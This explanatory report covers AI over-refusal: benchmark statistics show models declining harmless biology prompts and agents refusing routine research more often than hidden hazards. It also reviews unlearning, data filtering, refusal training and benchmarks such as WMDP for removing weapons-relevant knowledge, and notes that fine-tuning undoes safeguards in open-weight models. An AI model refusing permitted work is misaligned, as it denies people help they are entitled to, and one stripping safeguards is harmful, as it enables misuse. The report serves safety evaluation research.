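# Removing hazardous biological and chemical knowledge from language models: what counts as success and how it is tested

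## The problem and the four things success can mean

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast body of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions, explain papers and help plan experiments. Much of that text is scientific, and a small part of the science concerns toxins, pathogens and explosives. Developers and academic researchers are trying to build general-purpose models that cannot or will not help anyone make a weapon, but that still serve the far larger number of people who want help with ordinary biology and chemistry. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. It also reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the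 models would meaningfully help a novice make a weapon. How much this raises the real-world risk remains uncertain, since an attacker still needs equipment, regulated materials and skill in complex procedures.

### One body of knowledge, many users

A vaccine maker has to know how to grow a virus and how it enters a cell. A doctor treating a poisoned patient has to know how the toxin acts, and a mining engineer has to know how explosives behave in rock. An attacker would want some of the same knowledge, which is usually called *dual-use*. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a guide from the body that oversees the international ban on chemical weapons, applies the term to chemicals or equipment that have peaceful uses but can also serve as weapons or help to make them.

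The treaty behind that ban counts every toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it, unless someone makes, holds or uses it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. For example, chlorine is legal for treating water but not for filling shells.

This rule is hard to apply to a language model. An inspector can examine a factory and its stores, but a model receives only a few lines of text, and a student, a toxicologist and a poisoner may all type the same ones. Companies that can see a customer's whole account can judge intent only somewhat better. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a threat assessment in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed five disrupted cases of use that could have supported biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with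 gain-of-function work, which enhances a pathogen in the laboratory to understand it. Anthropic conceded that intent is difficult to determine, especially when a sophisticated user hides it.

### How a model comes to hold knowledge

A model is a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters, which developers set by training. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. The loss measures how bad a prediction was. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss is −ln p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Training shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over the whole body of text.

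Pretraining is the first and most expensive round of this process, and it gives the model most of what it knows. Even the small models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) have 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens. Nobody enters facts one by one. A model's knowledge of a virus is spread across many weights, which the model also uses for other things.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a much smaller set of text. It works the same way as the original training but costs far less. A developer can use fine-tuning to add a safeguard, but anyone with access to the weights can also use it to remove one.

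Who has that access depends on how the developer releases the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and lets people send in questions, so it can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI rolled back an April 2025 update of its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found that the update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because no one can recall the downloaded copies. Openness has benefits, including independent research and less concentration of power. It also matters more with time. *The 2026 Singapore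 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months.

### Three ways to intervene

The most common method is to train the model to refuse, by fine-tuning it on examples of hazardous requests being politely refused. This is meant to change what the model does with its knowledge, and it mostly leaves the knowledge in place.

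Unlearning also starts from a finished model, but it tries to remove chosen knowledge by changing the weights. It needs a forget set, the material the model should lose, and a retain set, the material it should keep. Training then disrupts the model's processing of the forget set while keeping its processing of the retain set nearly unchanged.

Pretraining data filtering happens earliest. The developer removes chosen documents from the training text so that the model is never trained on them. The developer has to decide what to filter before the most expensive stage of development, and may not discover that the filter was bad until the end of a long training run.

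A developer can combine all three, and a closed model usually has separate filters around it as well.

### Four criteria

The simplest sign of success is that the model fails questions about hazards. Because publishing questions about how to make weapons would be dangerous, testers ask about proxy knowledge, which is close to the dangerous knowledge but can be published. They usually use a multiple-choice test such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024).

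The model should also still answer benign science questions. Any harmless ability lost along with the hazardous knowledge is collateral loss. General exams detect large losses, but the subjects most at risk are those closely related to the hazard, so a good average over history, law and algebra is little evidence that the model can still answer harmless virology questions.

Success can also be judged by the model's conduct, meaning that it should decline hazardous requests and answer harmless ones. Both must be measured, because a model that declines everything would score perfectly on the hazardous requests. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that some current models freely give out high-risk information, while others refuse ordinary biology questions. Measuring either fault requires first deciding which requests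 a model should decline. Marshall and colleagues propose that models withhold a very narrow set of catastrophic topics from all general users, open a middle band of dual-use research to verified scientists, and always answer the rest, including high-level questions about frightening subjects. They describe the real boundary as a gradient, so two careful testers could disagree about the same prompt.

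Finally, all of this should survive further training. Relearning is the return of removed knowledge through fine-tuning, and tamper resistance is the amount of work it takes to undo a safeguard by changing the model itself. This criterion matters most for open-weight models, but it also applies to closed models that customers can fine-tune. Even fine-tuning on harmless text, with no malicious intent, can weaken a safeguard. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the process laborious.

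### Where the criteria pull apart

A model that refuses to share hazardous knowledge still holds it. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work by Jain and others, who found that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" over a capability without removing it, so a little more fine-tuning revives it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that deliberately keeps hazardous knowledge in the model, but has the model refuse to use it unless the operator's own software inserts a special marker. Vetted scientists could then use the full model. The paper acknowledges that anyone who gets around the marker can also reach the knowledge.

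An ignorant model has the opposite defect, because lacking knowledge doesn't make a model decline to answer. Bengio and colleagues note that even leading models give confident but incorrect answers at significant rates. A worried parent who asks about a swallowed cleaning product is worse off with an invented answer than with a refusal. When Li and colleagues put two hazard questions to an unlearned model in a stress test, it produced gibberish. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when the prompt supplied it, as a search tool might, so a model given such information needs to refuse as well.

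The clash between losing the hazard and keeping the science is the hardest to engineer away. A model that has lost all of virology passes the hazard test and is useless to the vaccine maker. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trouble to the shared weights: hazardous and benign tasks have vocabulary and lines of reasoning in common, so a change aimed at one spreads to the other. Li and colleagues saw it in their own results. Their unlearned model kept its college biology and lost introductory virology, and they wrote that the method "unlearns too much". The trade-off is explicit in the quantity that their training minimises:

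total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model's internal activity on hazardous text moves away from its old pattern, and the retain loss rises as its activity on benign text drifts. The number α, which someone has to choose, sets how heavily that drift counts. The retain set consisted of general encyclopedia text, and no value of α will protect a subject that the set does not cover.

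Unlearning in particular tends to be fragile. Casper and colleagues observe that when a method applied to an already trained model does withstand several rounds of fine-tuning, the model has usually lost a good deal of general knowledge and fluency.

### Correcting a score for chance

Multiple-choice scores need one adjustment before anyone compares them. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing still gets 25%, the chance level. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses blindly at the others, and let c stand for the chance level. Its expected score s is then

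s = k + (1 − k) × c

which rearranges to

k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

With four options, k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75, where s is the raw score and k is the corrected score. A raw score of 25% becomes 0, 40% becomes 20%, and 100% stays at 100%. The correction matters most for comparisons. When the raw score falls from 65% to 45%, the corrected score falls from 53% to 27%, a loss of half, while the raw score loses less than a third.

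The formula assumes blind guessing. A model that can rule out two of the four options will score 50% on questions it cannot answer, and the formula will credit it with knowing a third of them. On a test of 400 questions, pure guessing gives a score within about four points of 25% nineteen times in twenty, so scores of 22% and 28% are both consistent with guessing. A score well below chance usually has a cause other than deeper ignorance, such as the model declining to answer or replying in a form that the marking software rejects. Partly for this reason, it helps to record knowledge and refusal separately, as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets out to do for hazardous biology.

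### A worked example

Suppose a society of stage magicians wants a model that will not reveal how its tricks work but will still teach optics, mechanics and theatre history. It writes two four-option tests of 400 questions each, one on the secrets and one on ordinary stagecraft. An unmodified model scores 70% on secrets and 85% on stagecraft. The society then tests three alternatives. Model A has had refusal training, model B has had unlearning, and model C was trained from scratch on text without the magicians' manuals. The society also fine-tunes each model on the same small set of manuals and repeats the secrets test. The numbers are invented and are not evidence of which method is better in practice. Figures in brackets are corrected for chance.

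| | Model A (refusal) | Model B (unlearning) | Model C (filtering) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets test | 70% (60%) | 28% (4%) | 40% (20%) |
| Stagecraft test | 82% (76%) | 58% (44%) | 85% (80%) |
| Declines requests for secrets | 95% | 10% | 5% |
| Declines harmless requests | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| Secrets test after fine-tuning | 73% (64%) | 61% (48%) | 46% (28%) |

Model B has the best result on the secrets test, where its 28% is indistinguishable from guessing. But its stagecraft score fell from 85% to 58%, or from 80% to 44% when corrected for guessing, so it lost nearly half of what it should have kept. Model C is the best at teaching stagecraft and has the lowest secrets score of the three after fine-tuning. Even before fine-tuning, though, it contains a fifth of the secrets and gives out whatever it has to anyone who asks. Its over-refusal rate is only 1% because it declines almost nothing.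 Model A has by far the best refusal behavior, with an 87-point gap between how often it declines requests for secrets and how often it declines harmless requests, but it still contains every secret.

The best choice depends on how the society plans to release the model, which an average over the rows would hide. If it keeps the weights on its own server, lets nobody retrain them, and has someone monitor the conversations, model A may work well. If it publishes the weights, a rival can fine-tune the refusals away and extract the secrets, so model C is safer despite its worse score on the secrets test. Model B makes sense only if the weights stay private and a single leaked trick would harm the society more than a poor education in stagecraft.

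## Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge

WMDP is a set of four-option questions about hazardous science that anyone can download. O'Brien and colleagues describe it as a widely used measure of safeguards. Many claims that a model has lost dangerous knowledge are based on a drop in this one score. How well the drop supports those claims depends on what the questions cover and how many of them a model can get right without knowing the subject.

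### How experts wrote the questions

Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard to find proxy knowledge they could publish. The lowest is general science, such as textbook cell biology, which a model should keep. The highest is information that would directly help someone make a weapon. Specialist knowledge, such as expert-level virology, lies in between, and every WMDP question comes from this middle level. Their working assumption is that a model that loses the middle level will also lose the highest.

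A question can serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in several ways. It may cover a precursor, which is research that someone would have to understand before taking a more dangerous step. It may cover a close neighbour, as in chemistry, where the danger varies widely within a single topic and the question writers stayed close to the hazardous material without including it. Or it may cover one component of a hazard, such as one part of a piece of malicious software.

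Academics and technical consultants wrote the WMDP questions, starting from threat models that set out the steps an attacker would have to complete and where a language model might help. In biology, the steps are having the idea, repeated rounds of designing, building and testing, and release. The questions cover these steps unevenly. For release, the writers used only historical cases and deliberately added nothing about pandemic agents. They also concentrated on diseases that spread from person to person, so the biology score measures knowledge of viruses more than knowledge of toxins. They favoured offensive knowledge over defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, because a developer who uses WMDP as a target for removal would otherwise remove that too.

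At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. In a separate review for sensitive information, domain experts flagged any question that worried them, and the team immediately dropped it. Most of their concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged each question in those subjects. Finally, with help from outside lawyers, the team checked the whole set against US export controls, which restrict the sharing of weapons-related technical information. The project cost more than $200,000.

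It is debatable whether the public can do without all the knowledge in the test's middle level. The test has 228 questions on viral vectors, which are viruses that researchers adapt to carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues grant that this research has significant benefits for gene therapy but believe that wide public access to it brings little value, and a gene therapist might well disagree. Another 135 questions concern ways in which more people could get hold of pathogens. By the paper's own account, a low-skilled person could find most of that knowledge online, so a model that fails those questions is less convenient for an attacker but does not put most of the knowledge out of reach.

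### Size, revisions and marking

WMDP now has 3,668 questions, more than half of them about cybersecurity. The table gives the size of each part and the scores that Li and colleagues measured for four unmodified models from 2023. Figures in brackets are corrected for chance.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,273 | 408 | 1,987 |
| Share of the whole | 35% | 11% | 54% |
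| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% (52%) | 45.8% (28%) | 44.0% (25%) |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% (67%) | 58.6% (45%) | 49.7% (33%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% (66%) | 55.2% (40%) | 52.0% (36%) |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% (76%) | 64.7% (53%) | 55.3% (40%) |

An average over all the questions would mostly measure hacking, so anyone interested in weapons has to read the biology and chemistry scores separately.

The first release, in March 2024, was larger, with 4,157 questions according to the launch announcement by Li and colleagues. The team cut the set by about an eighth the following month. According to the project's notes, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, they removed biology questions that people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI had identified as having too little potential for misuse, and cybersecurity questions that were too long to run efficiently. Scores from the first release are therefore not strictly comparable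 with later ones. The current version of the WMDP paper still contains a few results from the old set, including its test of whether fine-tuning brings the knowledge back.

The questions have hardly changed since. CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's download page, lists their last update as April 2024. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, part of a library of ready-made tests maintained by the UK government's AI Security Institute, still offered the same 3,668 questions in February 2026. A fixed set makes results comparable across years. But the questions and answers have been public for more than two years and may have entered the training text of newer models, which could then reproduce memorized answers to questions they would otherwise get wrong.

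Testers also mark the answers in different ways. Li and colleagues show the model a question with its four options and count as its answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it rates most probable as the next token. This method always yields an answer, even from a model that would refuse the same question in conversation. Inspect Evals instead has the model write its choice in a fixed format and counts the correct letters, so a refusal is scored as a wrong answer.

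### What a low score and a high score mean

Li and colleagues claim that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to put the facts together into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. On this reading, GPT-4's 82% in biology did not prove that the model was dangerous, while a score near 25% would be real reassurance.

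The reassuring half of the claim holds only if performance on the public questions tracks the dangerous knowledge that nobody publishes, and if the score reflects everything the model knows.

Li and colleagues tested whether unlearning publishable material also reduces a model's knowledge of more sensitive material. While writing the biology part of the benchmark, they had set aside 122 questions as too sensitive to release. They gave both the public and the withheld questions to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, before and after applying Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the unlearning method they introduced with the benchmark. The model's accuracy on the two sets was similar before the treatment and fell to similar levels afterward. RMU did not use either set of questions for training, so the loss did carry over from the publishable material to the more sensitive material.

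This check is useful but small, covering one model, one method and one subject. With 122 questions, the margin of error is eight or nine points in either direction, so there could be a moderate gap between results described as "similar". The same team wrote both sets in the same format, so any flaw in its style of question would affect both. The paper's claim that models with lower scores are shown to be less capable of malicious use also goes beyond this evidence. The withheld questions test more sensitive knowledge, but nobody attempted a task.

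The second condition can fail in more ways. Li and colleagues point out that a model may know more than its answers reveal. A model might also do badly because it has seldom seen multiple-choice questions. This concern is greatest for models trained on filtered text, because a filter aimed at biology could also remove biology quizzes. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that tripped their filter. Both models gained about two points on the hazard questions and the gap between them remained, so the filtered model did know less.

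### Guessing from the options

All four models in the table scored higher on WMDP's biology questions than on the introductory virology questions in MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, even though the WMDP questions are meant to be more specialized. GPT-4 scored 82% on WMDP biology and 58% on MMLU virology, and Mixtral-8x7B scored 75% and 50%. Flawed or unusually hard MMLU questions could explain some of the gap, but part of the explanation is that a model can often find the right answer to a WMDP question without any expertise.

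The simplest way to guess the answer is to pick the longest option. O'Brien and colleagues found that this rule alone scores 46% on the biology part, or 28% after correction for chance. Exam writers tend to add qualifications to the correct answer so that nobody can dispute it, and they spend less effort on the wrong ones.

For a harmless example, suppose the options are "The Sun burns hotter in July", "The Earth is nearer the Sun in summer", "Winds blow from the south" and "The tilt of the Earth's axis makes sunlight fall more directly on each hemisphere during its own summer". Someone could choose the last option without reading the question because it is by far the longest. Someone who knows some astronomy could also choose it without reading the question, because it is the only option they would accept as an explanation of anything.

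To find out how much of WMDP has this weakness, O'Brien and colleagues gave three other models only the answer options from each biology question. The models scored 55%, 51% and 50%, about twice the chance level. The highest score came from Llama 3.3 70B, whose training text reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so memorised answers probably don't explain its score. All three models were right on the same 405 questions, almost a third of the total. If their correct answers had been unrelated, all three would have been right on only about 180, so the models were evidently responding to many of the same cues.

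O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a guess-resistant subset. Their own unfiltered model, trained from scratch, scored 53% on the full biology part, 73% on the guessable questions and 43% on the guess-resistant ones. After correction for chance, removing the guessable questions lowers the model's apparent knowledge from 37% to 24%.

Some of that drop reflected real knowledge, however. As the astronomy example suggests, someone who knows the subject can often spot the one true statement among four, and the models may have done the same. A trick such as counting words should work equally well for a model that has read no virology, but the filtered models scored between 49% and 57% on the guessable questions, well below the unfiltered model's 73%. So these 405 questions seem to measure both knowledge and test-taking skill, and dropping them makes the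 score depend less on test-taking skill but loses a little information about what the models know.

The subset also doesn't rule out guessing. The published figures imply that the same three models, still without seeing the question, would score about 34%, 29% and 27% on the remaining 868 questions. These scores are close to chance, but the selection itself lowered them because it removed only questions that all three models had answered correctly. A fourth model that relies on other cues might do better.

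The second remedy changes the format. In a cloze test the model never sees the options side by side. The tester runs it four times, each time with the question followed by a single candidate answer, and measures how likely the model finds that answer. If the answer has n tokens, and the model gives them probabilities p₁ to pₙ in turn, then

score = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and the candidate with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by the length is essential, because every additional token makes the whole answer less probable. Take an answer of two tokens, each with probability 0.2, and another of ten tokens, each with probability 0.3. The totals are −3.2 and −12.0, so without the division the short answer would win simply by being short. The averages are −1.6 and −1.2, and the long one wins because the model found its words more predictable.

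The cloze format rules out any strategy that depends on comparing the options, such as choosing the longest or eliminating the implausible. Some questions make no sense without the list of options, such as those with the answer "All of the above" or those that ask which of several things is the most important. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to identify 197 such questions, which left 1,076 for the cloze version.

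The cloze version and the guess-resistant questions have different weaknesses. The cloze version still includes guessable questions that suit its format, and a model may rank an answer first because its stock phrases are fluent. The cloze format is also harder, because a model that would pick the right answer from a list can fail to rank it first when scoring each candidate separately. A low cloze score is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems, and a model with such a score might still be of some use to an attacker. A middling score on the guess-resistant questions may still partly reflect guessing. The evidence that knowledge has been removed is most convincing when both scores fall.

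One failed experiment suggests that shortcuts can distort results unexpectedly. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology documents to their training text to reduce the models' knowledge further, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. False statements should not teach a model true ones, and the researchers guess that text resembling biology made the models better at exploiting the style of the questions. If so, a model's WMDP score can rise by a few points after an intervention without the model having learned anything dangerous.

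### Chemistry and explosives

The evidence is much thinner outside biology. WMDP's threat model for chemistry covers both chemical weapons and explosives, and it follows an attacker through obtaining materials, making and purifying a substance, analyzing it, moving it and using it. But WMDP has only 408 chemistry questions, and 127 of them test general knowledge of the substances and their properties. Some stages have very few questions, with 19 on purification and 21 on analysis. On 19 questions, a model that guesses blindly could score anywhere from about 5% to 45%. WMDP also groups the questions by stage rather than by type of weapon, so a tester cannot tell from the breakdown how much a model knows about explosives.

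Li and colleagues used the chemistry questions to measure models but did not try to make any model unlearn the subject, because they were less certain than in biology that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. They did not explain why, but a likely reason is that so much of chemistry is dual-use.

Their results also show, incidentally, how removing biology and cybersecurity knowledge affects chemistry. After RMU, Zephyr-7B's chemistry score stayed at 45.8%, while Mixtral-8x7B's fell by half a point and Yi-34B's by about three points. Three older unlearning methods with the same targets lowered Zephyr-7B's chemistry score by 4 to 12 points, but they also lowered its MMLU score by 7 to 17 points, which looks like general damage. A precise method aimed at biology therefore leaves chemistry knowledge largely intact. This is useful for chemists, but a developer who has removed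 knowledge of pathogens still has to address nerve agents and bombs separately.

The WMDP project's notes on Ecosyste.ms list forget sets for biology and cybersecurity but none for chemistry. Anyone who wants to try unlearning chemical knowledge therefore has to assemble the text first, and might reasonably hesitate to publish it. O'Brien and colleagues, whose filter relies heavily on WMDP's collection of biology papers, covered only biology.

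Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, treat the three parts of WMDP, including the chemistry questions, as successive requests to forget something, but they leave the model's weights unchanged. Their system clusters the material to be forgotten by meaning and has a language model write a plain-language refusal rule for each cluster. If a question is close enough to the clusters, a language model reads the nearest rules and decides whether one applies.

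This system refused 95% of the chemistry questions with Qwen3-14B as the underlying model and 93% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It refused about 3% of MMLU questions with either model. A simpler filter, which only asked the model whether a question fell within the forbidden domain, refused 76% of the chemistry questions with Qwen and 33% with Llama, and between 15% and 28% of MMLU questions.

These are good results for a refusal system, but they are not evidence of removal, since the rules leave the model's knowledge of chemistry intact. MMLU is also a lenient test of whether the system refuses harmless questions, and the 3% refusal rate there doesn't show how often it would refuse a student's ordinary question about toxicology or mining.

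### Beyond the reach of a four-option question

Making a weapon takes practical skill as well as factual knowledge. Li and colleagues say that some of their biology questions test tacit knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot a failed experiment. But choosing the right diagnosis from four options is weak evidence of being able to notice the fault in the lab, and even weaker evidence of having the manual skill to fix it.

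They also answer the broader objection that an attacker's real obstacles are equipment and materials. They argue that laboratory automation and outsourcing may lower those obstacles, that some knowledge helps people get round them, and that knowing about a deadlier agent raises the expected harm even if the obstacles remain. These are fair reasons to measure knowledge, but a knowledge score still does not estimate how likely someone is to succeed.

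Multiple-choice tests also don't measure planning. Each question stands alone, so a model never has to choose an approach, put the steps in order or notice that an early decision has ruled out a later one. Li and colleagues had this ability in mind when they warned against inferring danger from a high score. O'Brien and colleagues add that real biological capability may require interpreting images and using software tools, which a text-only quiz doesn't test. They point to other researchers who have used harder questions with images, and exercises in which people play attackers. Such studies come closer to measuring the real risk, but they cost more and are harder to repeat on every new version of a model.

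The format also leaves out conversation. A person who wants help will ask follow-up questions, describe what went wrong and paste in papers, and a model can be useful in such an exchange even if it didn't know the answer at the start. Li and colleagues used MT-Bench, a test with several turns of dialogue, to check that the unlearned models were still fluent and generally helpful, but not to test what a persistent user could get out of them. O'Brien and colleagues did not fine-tune their models into chatbots, because all the planned tests were single questions.

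## Refusal tests on deployed models

In a refusal test, the tester sends a deployed model requests in ordinary language, as a customer would, and records whether each reply contains what the tester asked for. The replies depend on the model's refusal training and any filters the developer has added, whereas a multiple-choice score measures what the model can recognise.

### Two sets of requests and two error rates

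Experts write a set of hazardous requests that a model should decline and a set of harmless requests that it should answer. The miss rate is the share of hazardous requests that the model answers, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it declines. The table shows five invented models, each tested on 100 hazardous and 100 harmless requests.

| Behavior | Hazardous requests declined | Harmless requests declined | Difference |
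|---|---|---|---|
| Declines everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Declines half at random | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reacts to alarming words | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Judges the content well | 80 | 5 | 75 |

The first model looks best from the hazardous column alone, which does not separate the last two, and the model that answers everything looks best from the harmless column alone. The difference between the columns roughly measures how well a model distinguishes hazardous requests from harmless ones, and it is zero for the three models that do not distinguish them at all. It also treats refusing a harmless request as being as serious as answering a hazardous one, which few people would accept because answering a hazardous request could contribute to a catastrophe.

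Far less than half of real traffic is hazardous. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is hazardous and that the last model in the table handles a million requests. It refuses 80 of the 100 hazardous requests and 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 625 harmless requests for each hazardous one. With an over-refusal rate of 0.1%, it would refuse about 12 harmless requests for each hazardous one. A difference of one or two percentage points in over-refusal therefore matters a great deal to users, even though it looks small in a table of results.

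### Refusals and blocks

A request can fail because refusal training leads the model to decline it or because a classifier blocks it. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that screens the user's prompt, the model's reply or both. Like the model, it can reject harmless requests or let harmful ones through, and its developer can retrain it without changing the model. If it blocks a prompt before it reaches the model, testers can't tell whether the model would have refused.

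A customer may struggle to tell whether a classifier blocked a request or the model itself refused it. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, both return the same status, and only an additional field identifies the classifier. A tester who ignores that field is measuring the whole service, which is reasonable for judging what the public can get but reveals little about the model.

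Like a refusal, a classifier's block on a request does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. At the launch of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic described it as the same model as Claude Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that only Fable 5 has the classifiers that can decline requests. These classifiers stop Fable 5 from answering some requests, but the knowledge is still in the weights.

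### Direct questions: BioTIER

Marshall and colleagues built BioTIER to measure how often models answer biology prompts they should decline and decline prompts they should answer. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review. For a general user, a model should decline 398 of them (249 on catastrophic topics and 149 from the middle band of dual-use research) and answer the other 144. The writers varied the prompts' length, tone and directness so that a model could not do well just by reacting to alarming words.

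The team tested 52 models from ten developers in the spring and early summer of 2026, sending each prompt ten times, each time as a single message. A block reported by the service counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models voted on whether the reply contained the specific information requested. Replies that gave this information with warnings counted as answers, and replies that gave only generic information counted as refusals.

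The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the hazardous prompts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, and eight Claude models exceeded 90%. But the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1%, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 only 28.1%. The highest rate among open-weight models was 47.1%.

A model can score well on average and still do poorly on one theme. A single theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name, accounted for over 40% of the mistakes that each of the four strictest models made on hazardous prompts. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme.

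Over-refusal was much rarer. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but the strictest answered fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and the other strict Claude models answered between 86% and 90%. The harmless prompts they refused were mostly high-level or commonly known questions about risky subjects, so they would seldom have refused DNA chemistry homework. The team had included the questions about risky subjects to find out where each model starts refusing.

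Marshall and colleagues conclude that stronger refusal does not have to increase over-refusal. Their best evidence comes from four models that they retested on 2 July, only weeks after the first run, using the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Hazardous prompts declined, May | Hazardous prompts declined, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
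| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 28 points, while its score on the harmless prompts changed by no more than about two points, or roughly three of 144 prompts. The share of its refusals that came from a service-level block rose from none in May to almost all in July, so the improvement probably came from a new or newly activated filter rather than a change in the model.

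This result contradicts the idea that every gain in safety reduces usefulness, but it comes from one model, which in July still answered more than a quarter of the hazardous prompts. No model in the study declined over 90% of the hazardous prompts while answering over 90% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts were also shorter and more conceptual on average than the hazardous ones, so a safeguard could have told some of them apart by style.

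The table also shows how quickly these results go out of date. Two of the four models became markedly more permissive within weeks, without a change of name.

BioTIER records whether a model answers, not whether the answer is correct or useful. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, ran 32 models on toxin-related protein design tasks and screened the output with prediction software. They found almost no correlation (−0.05) between how often a model refused and how often the software flagged its output as a plausible risk. Some models never refused but were so bad at the task that almost none of their output was flagged. The software only predicts risk, and nobody made the proteins, but the result is a good reason not to treat a low refusal rate as a measure of danger.

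Some models instead refuse too many harmless requests. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) found that two of five small open-weight models refused more than 80% of benign biology prompts, though it was a weekend hackathon project with only 23 such prompts.

### Hazards in the data: BioSecBench-Refusal

Researchers increasingly use models as agents that open files, run software and work through a task in many steps. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests refusal by such agents with 107 tasks written by 14 experts. Of these, 61 are routine analyses that the experts adapted from published research. The other 46 are "constructed threats", fictional projects in which the written request looks unremarkable but the attached data contain a hazard that an agent can notice only by analyzing the data.

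A routine task may look more alarming than a constructed threat, because the constructed threats were written to avoid obvious warning words. An antivenom task, for example, can't be described without mentioning a toxin.

The team tested 16 configurations, each a model paired with the software that runs it as an agent, and ran every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on constructed threats. Nearly every configuration refused routine research more often than it refused the threats. A model that refused at random would refuse both equally often, so most of the safeguards did worse than chance at identifying hazardous work on this test. The gap widened from biosafety level 1 to level 3, on a four-level scale of how much containment a laboratory needs.

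Wintermute and colleagues counted blocks by the provider's filter separately from refusals by the model, and blocks outnumbered refusals in most configurations. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model refused another 4%.

Across the 16 configurations, refusal rates on the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the surface wording of the request triggers refusal in both. The correlation alone can't establish that. It would also be high if all 16 configurations had excellent judgment and differed only in how cautious they were, since the more cautious ones would refuse more tasks of both kinds.

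The tasks full of technical warning words drew more refusals than the tasks with the real hazards, which is better support for their reading. Many of the blocks also came before the agent had done any analysis. A decisive test would keep the biology the same and change only the wording.

The team also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok then correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the constructed threats, compared with 13% when they were told to do the work. Wintermute and colleagues see some promise in this but call the estimates preliminary because the filters left few unblocked runs to study.

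The results for routine tasks are less encouraging. In one configuration, the filter blocked 40% of them, and GPT-5.5 itself rejected another 20% when asked to judge them. Letting a model reason may make it more likely to refuse requests of all kinds.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

BioTIER suggests that most models rarely refuse harmless biology requests, while BioSecBench-Refusal suggests that many refuse legitimate biology requests more often than hazardous ones. Both tested several of the same models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, within a few months of each other, and both found the Claude Opus models among the strictest. Their results differ mostly because they define errors differently.

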